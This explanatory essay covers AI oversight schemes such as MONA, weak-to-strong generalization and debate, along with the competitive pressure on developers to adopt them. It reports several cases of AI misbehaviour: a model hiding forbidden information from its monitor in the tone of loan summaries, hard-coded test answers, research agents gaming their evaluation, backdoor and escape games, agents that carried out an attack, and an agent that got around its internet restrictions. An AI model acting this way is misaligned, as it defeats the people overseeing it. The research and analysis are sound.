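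With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary presented these figures as a strength when the applicant was Welsh, but warned of very little disposable income when the same applicant was English. The monitor almost never objected. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its score was about the highest possible without that information.

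MONA's advantage disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. A track record can cause the same problem if it includes the results of the actions the overseer is supposed to judge in advance.

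The experiments do not give a general figure for the performance lost. In the loan task, an agent could be right at most 70% of the time using cash flow alone, but always right if it also used nationality, which was forbidden. In other tasks, MONA would also exclude good strategies that people cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, although they expect MONA to allow superhuman performance and to surpass imitation. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because those systems could still do only limited harm.

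The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. A chatbot that flatters users earns its reward immediately, and in the programming task the model could write code that hard-coded the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately. In Camera Dropbox, letting the agent plan further ahead compensated for poor approval estimates but also made the hack more likely.

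### Training strong models on weak labels

MONA restricts a system to what its overseer can judge. Researchers have also tested whether a strong model can outperform the supervisor whose judgments it learns from. Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. In it, a small model stands in for the human and a large model for a future system more capable than people.

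As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, researchers train the small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples. They train the large model on those labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

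A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from its original training on text or images. The supervisor's weak labels mainly need to show it which task to do. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified model that the student can outperform its supervisor when the original training gives it a good enough start. Performance improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias, because consistent mistakes, unlike random ones, do not average out.

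Later experiments found other limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor labelled images that differed from those it had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. This matters because future overseers may be much weaker than the systems they oversee.

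Better training methods can recover much more of the gap, at least on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. The supervisor had only 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production.

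The agents could test their ideas on an evaluation server that reported their scores. Scoring them requires correct answers, which nobody would have for work that people cannot judge. Anthropic limits its claim to problems with outcomes that someone can grade. It also reports that the agents gamed the task in ways it had not expected.

The PGR is also an average, so rare actions barely affect it. A supervisor who judges 10,000 Go moves and makes one mistake, rejecting the equivalent of move 37, is right 99.99% of the time. A student that learned the same mistake would have a nearly perfect score but would never play that move.

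### Success rates at a stated skill gap

Weak-to-strong experiments usually use students that are not trying to deceive their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied language models that were. In four games, one model plays an overseer, called the Guard, and another tries to defeat the oversight. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, like a chess player's. The Guard's chance of winning is

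1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is its opponent's. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability, then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model rated 400 points above the first Guard. The calculation allows for bootstrapping, in which each model that passes oversight becomes the Guard for a stronger one.

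| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate figure is much higher than the rest but only 1.7 percentage points better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved as general ability increased, while debaters' skill at misleading them stayed about the same.

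The opposite happened in Backdoor Code, where general ability helped attackers more than Guards. This was because more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

In these estimates, every step of bootstrapping has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% success rate each give only a 73% chance overall. Using more steps makes each gap smaller but adds more chances of failure. The table already uses the best number of steps for each game. The rates depend on fitted lines that may not hold for stronger models, and Engels and colleagues prompted the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be.

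### Judges with and without an opposing debater

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one expert, the consultant, argues for a single answer. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles approval training because the judge hears only the case for the proposal. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. If this holds generally, a more capable system makes unaided approval less reliable.

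*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing both sides argued (debate) than after hearing only one (consultancy). Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against those views.

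*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar result from newer experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group improved by 16 percentage points, but it began about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

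A weighted vote among several human judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges' accuracy on a related question, instead of the one debated, rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that they learned something they could apply elsewhere.

AI judges benefited less consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the decrease could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They gave AI judges programming and logic problems with proposed answers from stronger models, and added a critic that could agree or disagree with each answer.

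The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

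One of the successful pairings shows that a model can judge answers to problems it usually can't solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. With a critic's help, Gemini 3 Flash scored 14 points higher as a judge of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers than it did under consultancy. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a judge may need only one good objection in these tasks.

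The judges in these experiments could see the whole problem. In earlier experiments, only the debaters could read the text, and debate helped partly because they could show the judge the relevant evidence. Debate can therefore give an overseer some missing knowledge, provided the debaters can point to it. It is less useful when the knowledge is spread across millions of training examples that nobody could quote.

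There is also evidence that debate can be a useful training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned mathematics with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors when there was no critic, but the judge stayed accurate throughout training when a critic was added, and the method recovered 45% of the performance gap. The researchers warn that, without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

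### Which ceilings better help can raise

Designers fix a quantilizer's ceiling relative to the base distribution when they choose q, but better help for the demonstrators can change that distribution. If the demonstrators used a Go program and played the rare move 2% of the time, an imitator would play it equally often. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then play it every time, and its limit on hidden harm relative to those demonstrations would stay the same.

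In delegative reinforcement learning, an advisor with better tools would find the best action more often, which would reduce the number of queries. But by design, the agent still could not take any action the advisor would never take, which limits its performance. Better tools raise this limit only by giving the advisor new actions to demonstrate, and those actions must still never lead into a trap.

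MONA's ban on learning from later rewards is also fixed, but the overseer's foresight can improve. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on whether a step will prove useful. But in the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack.

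Debate has the most adjustable ceiling, because a stronger opponent can find flaws that the judge would have missed. The ceiling still depends on whether the judge can settle the final point and whether a debater can locate the flaw, which obfuscated arguments can prevent. In experiments, human judges improved with help from debate but still made many mistakes, so the results show that the ceiling can rise but not how far.

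People can also learn to recognise good actions they would once have rejected. Go players have studied move 37 since 2016, and an overseer who knows it might now approve a similar move in advance. But players learned it from a program that needed no one's approval to play it. If every system had to wait for approval, overseers would have fewer such examples to learn from, and this ceiling would probably rise more slowly.

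## Whether developers would adopt schemes with these costs

However high a scheme's ceiling, the scheme protects people only if developers use it, and developers who compete with one another have reasons not to. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Relying on a human overseer makes a system more expensive, slower or less capable than it would otherwise be.
2. A rival that skips the overseer can sell a cheaper or better system, and so gains customers and investment.
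3. The careful developer then has to drop the scheme, lose ground, or keep it only for the few customers who will pay extra.
4. Whichever it chooses, most of the AI in use ends up without that oversight.

The costs and ceilings already described support the first step for most schemes. The other steps depend on how large the gap is and on how customers, rivals and governments respond.

### How small the gap has to be

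Christiano works through the argument in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, using a simple model in which the user's benefit is a system's efficiency multiplied by its safety. Efficiency compares the system's cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task. Safety is the share of the system's output that goes to what the user wants.

Suppose a safe system is 90% efficient, while an unsafe one is 100% efficient but diverts 5% of its output to other goals. The user gets 90 units from the first and 95 from the second, so a user who cares only about their own return will choose the unsafe system. Each such choice does little damage, but the diverted resources can be reinvested.

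How fast unsafe AI systems gain influence depends on how much more productive they are than safe ones. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. Suppose 1% of all wealth is in unsafe systems and the rest earns 7% a year. If the unsafe systems earn 70%, they make up about half of all wealth after ten years. If they earn 7.7%, their share rises only to 1.07%.

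Christiano concludes that society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but probably could not handle a tenfold one. A safe scheme therefore has to be nearly as efficient as the unsafe alternative. These thresholds are his judgment and do not come from data. With a 10% limit, a developer could afford the earlier $3 check on about one task in 15 if each task costs $2, and on about one in 150 if each costs 20 cents.

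Another reason he demands near-parity is that a researcher who accepts "probably competitive enough" can easily be too optimistic. According to *Desiderata for AI alignment*, if a scheme forbids some technique, it is easy to see that the scheme is uncompetitive but very hard to know by how much. MONA, for example, forbids learning from later rewards, and how much less competitive this makes it depends on how many good strategies people cannot foresee.

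### Hubinger's verdicts

In 2020, Hubinger judged amplification, approval-based training and debate by his two standards, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Most of his conclusions are conditional.

| Scheme | Could a team with a lead afford the training? | Would the finished system do the jobs people want done? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Probably, for reasoning and decision-making, but not for fine motor control | Yes, if people can always split hard tasks into easier ones; no, if the tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce |
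| Approval-based amplification | Perhaps more easily, because judging is usually easier than doing | Better than imitation if people recognise good ideas they would not have had; worse if the model learns to make bad ideas convincing |
| Debate | Uncertain: self-play has worked well in games, but a human judge limits the amount of training data | Very well in theory, but the theory assumes arbitrarily strong debaters |

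The safety checks that accompany amplification can also make training uncompetitive. In Hubinger's version, the amplified human inspects the model for deception, and training may stall if the model is too opaque to pass. Developers can train the model to pass the inspection, which makes success more likely but requires more oversight. This training may also teach the model to look safe without being safe. Hubinger expects approval-based training to make inspection harder if the model learns to hide how it wins approval.

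He cites a proof that, in debate, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in NEXP if the debaters are arbitrarily strong and can cross-examine earlier versions of each other. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. He estimates that approval-based amplification reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are short and easy to check. But no trained model is arbitrarily strong, and he accepts that the practical difference may be very small.

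The shortage of human verdicts is a more immediate problem. Hubinger suggests training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, but warns that this could create new safety and competitiveness problems. The later Gemini experiment used a weaker model to judge mathematics debates, which shows that debate training can run without a human judge on at least one kind of task.

Kokotajlo is less favourable to amplification. He thinks a project could have it ready reasonably soon but considers it uncompetitive in both cost and performance. Neither he nor Hubinger had results from a large amplified model, so their disagreement is about forecasts.

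Hubinger's list omits quantilization and delegative reinforcement learning. By his standards, a quantilizer's main weakness would be performance, and a delegative agent's would be the cost of keeping an advisor on call.

### Reasons a developer might pay

The argument fails at its second step if customers prefer the overseen system. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by a member of the team that built OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses "alignment tax" for any extra cost of aligning a model and gives InstructGPT as an example in which the tax was negative. InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human demonstrations and comparisons. On average, human evaluators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The essay's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The human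 judgments taught the model to be helpful, which customers wanted anyway.

That comparison did not account for safeguards that make a product less useful. OpenAI launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted those competitors. The essay notes that the products also differed in other ways. It warns that even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch. This is compatible with Christiano's more hopeful view of a 10% gap, because he is considering a society that can regulate and coordinate, while a single company may face its rivals alone.

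Companies have nevertheless paid for some safeguards without being forced to. In announcing its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have adopted similar protections against biological weapons. These examples support the claim that developers will accept a small overhead. However, a central part of ASL-3 is software that blocks dangerous content, and such software is much cheaper per use than human review.

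Hubinger points out that human review should also be fairly cheap if people mainly want advanced AI for a small number of high-level decisions. Customers may even pay more for a human decision-maker, because a human could be easier to negotiate with.

For some uses of AI, developers have no customers to lose. The essay on alignment taxes considers one such use, alignment research done by AI systems. If the computing for this research would cost 1% of the price of developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%, so a scheme that is ten or even a hundred times less efficient could be acceptable. Such a scheme would have few users, as the third step predicts, but its results could help everyone else, though only if they came before more capable models arrived.

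### Spending a lead and binding rivals

Rose (2019), in *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, compares a safety-minded AI developer to someone who starts a company to build safer cars, and asks what good this does if few people buy them. Christiano replied that customers care somewhat about safety, legislators may regulate it, and the leading companies might all invest if the costs were low enough. He suggests that if the leaders are willing, they could survive being less competitive to an extent that depends on the size of their lead, though he adds that the real situation is messier.

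Delaying a model uses up a company's lead. A company sixty days ahead of its competitors can add a sixty-day review to one model without falling behind, but it will fall behind if it adds the same review to the next model without first regaining the time.

The lead would matter most if AI progress became extremely rapid. Christiano imagines a project that could overtake the rest of the world in one week with an unsafe system, or in ten weeks with a safe one that is ten times less efficient. The safe system would be good enough unless a competitor was close behind. He considers this scenario unlikely. Kokotajlo assumes a similar scenario when he says that amplification's weaknesses might not matter, because the first project to build a rapidly self-improving system could attract enough investment to cover the extra cost.

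A law or agreement that binds every developer would remove the advantage of skipping oversight. Christiano thinks this is feasible if unsafe systems are only slightly more efficient than safe ones, because regulation would only need to make unsafe projects slightly harder, and the most efficient jurisdictions could act without the rest of the world. He would be surprised if governments could block unsafe systems that were many times more efficient. In an AXRP podcast interview with Filan, he says that people may have no practical way to stop delegating work to AI if nothing else is nearly as efficient.

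Existing laws only partly require the human oversight these schemes depend on. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These frameworks need not include any particular amount of human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes, it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, but does not specify how well. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

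### Why delay differs from money

When a human step takes a fixed amount of time, its share of the total time grows as the machine's work gets faster. If a person spends one hour reviewing a task that takes an AI system ten hours, and the system later learns to do the task in six minutes, the review's share of the total time rises from about 9% to about 91%.

| | Machine's work | Review | Total | Review as a share of the total |
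|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | 9% |
| After | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 6 minutes | 91% |

The machine is now a hundred times faster, but the whole process is only ten times faster because the review still takes an hour and still costs $60. A developer that skips the review used to finish 1.1 times as fast as one that keeps it, and now finishes eleven times as fast.

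If the tasks are independent, the developer can solve most of this problem by hiring more reviewers. One machine now completes ten tasks an hour, so ten reviewers working in parallel can keep up with it for $600 an hour. Each customer waits an extra hour, but the developer delivers as many tasks per day as its rival.

Adding reviewers does not speed up the work when each task depends on the result of the previous one. A chain of 100 six-minute tasks takes ten hours without review and 110 hours with an hour-long review of each task. One reviewer working eight hours a day would need two and a half working weeks for the reviews alone. AI research often involves such chains, because the result of one experiment determines the next.

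Designers can shorten the wait by reviewing only every tenth task. If each review still takes an hour, the chain then takes twenty hours, but the system may build nine tasks on an error before anyone sees it. Designers can also let the system continue while the reviewer reads, and discard the later work if the reviewer objects. In this example, an objection after an hour would waste the computing used for ten tasks. That loss is small if the work can be undone, but the approach offers no protection if one of those tasks leads into a trap.

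The essay on alignment taxes also distinguishes a development tax, which covers researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback, from a time-to-deployment tax, which is the calendar time needed to align a trained model. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and the team later reduced this to about three by reusing data and code. According to the essay, this improvement may not last, because more capable models will need new methods once people struggle to evaluate the models' work.

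Money and delay also affect a leading developer differently. A company can borrow money or raise it from investors, but every week of delay shortens its lead by a week. The percentage overhead in money also rises as automation gets cheaper. Christiano told Filan that the price of running a given AI system has tended to halve in roughly a year, and at that rate an overhead of 3% would pass 10% in less than two years.

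### The oversight gap

A company that can afford review may still do too little of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, make this distinction for companies that use AI to develop AI. They define three quantities:

- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight the research process needs.
- **Oversight capacity** is how much the company could achieve, given its staff's understanding, time and tools.
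- **The oversight gap** is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight the company actually achieves.

Suppose 1,000 changes a week need careful review, and a company's staff could review 600 but review only 400. Of the 600 unreviewed changes, 400 are beyond the staff's capacity. The company chose not to review the other 200, perhaps to save money or time. Better tools can reduce the shortfall in capacity, but competitive pressure directly affects the company's choice to review less than it could.

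Automating AI research can narrow or widen the oversight gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, people can monitor them continuously, and they may eventually make fewer errors than human researchers. They also free researchers to spend more time on oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that companies might use this time to advance capabilities instead. But automated researchers also produce more work to check, and each decision may matter more when progress is faster. People who no longer write code may also lose the knowledge they need to find errors in it.

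Some staff at the leading companies already describe this loss. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. It also quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with the code its model Claude produces.

Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure the gap, such as tracking how researchers spend their time and studying how past defects got through review. They do not try to set the right level of oversight, because people disagree about how much delay or expense it is worth. *Comprehension Audits* observes that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some measures of automation, but that neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits on development.

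### Anthropic's February 2026 policy change

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was a direct attempt to resist competitive pressure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The reason given is a version of the argument above. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability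 to do safety research.

Anthropic also made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It would follow the industry-wide recommendations where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's announcement also gives as reasons that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that government action was slow, and that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights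 "currently not possible".

Anthropic's policy change is strong evidence that competition affects safety commitments, because the company itself says so. It is weaker evidence about schemes that depend on human queries, since most of the safeguards involved concerned misuse and security. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed the policy in anticipation of being overtaken by a rival.

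Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy may also make future agreements between developers harder to reach. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that laboratories' safety pledges are worthless. A developer might accept an expensive scheme if its rivals did the same, but it has less reason to do so if it doubts they will keep their word.

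### Pauses and agreements since August 2026

Six months later, two leading companies accepted delays that no law required. OpenAI had found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that it paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

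OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

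These decisions are evidence against the strongest form of the competitive argument, that a company cannot slow down unless its rivals do. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, which is within Christiano's 10%, though the September measures may prove more burdensome. But OpenAI paused after failures had already happened, whereas overseer-based schemes require developers to accept a burden before anything goes wrong. Deployment queries also continue for as long as the system is in use, whereas a pause is temporary. Rivals did not wait for OpenAI either, and Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's wider pause.

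In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Neither company committed to slow down alone as part of this plan. Christiano's analysis would lead us to expect this, since a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by losing months of progress.

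On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the signatories include several direct competitors, the accord reduces the risk that one company bears these costs alone. But it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), and a signatory that ignores it faces no legal penalty. An auditor could report that a company had cut human review, but could not make the company restore it. Gizmodo reported that Trump appointed Jay Clayton in early October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but this did not make the accord binding.

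### Whether laboratories use these schemes

*Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate and amplification, in production. The statement is part of a review of earlier work, and the paper does not report asking the laboratories.

Several of the laboratories' own publications are consistent with this. Google DeepMind advised against using MONA for the time being. Anthropic plans, under its policy, to keep central logs of all critical activities in its own AI development, use AI systems to search the logs for problems, and regularly assess how its models behave. The examples of safety goals in its announcement include neither debate nor amplification.

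This is limited evidence, because companies do not publish everything they do. Under its policy, Anthropic will redact sensitive details, including those about its training methods, from its published risk reports. A laboratory could therefore train a model with debate without outsiders knowing.

Whether the statement is true also depends on what counts as scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits* gives two definitions. The 2016 definition covers any effective use of limited human oversight to align a model in training. Reward models and AI feedback would arguably qualify, and laboratories have used both for years. Anthropic still describes its models as shaped by a written constitution. The statement is more plausible under the narrower 2022 definition, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

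If developers do reject these schemes, cost may not be the reason. Google DeepMind based its advice about MONA on the limited harm that systems could do at the time. Debate and amplification may also be unready, since experiments so far have used small models, narrow tasks or judges who were often wrong. A laboratory could reject the schemes for these reasons without pressure from competitors.

The methods that laboratories do describe use less human time per task. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI. *Comprehension Audits* quotes him as placing Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4." At step 3, the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what the agents receive, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and people set the overall direction for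 hundreds or thousands of them.
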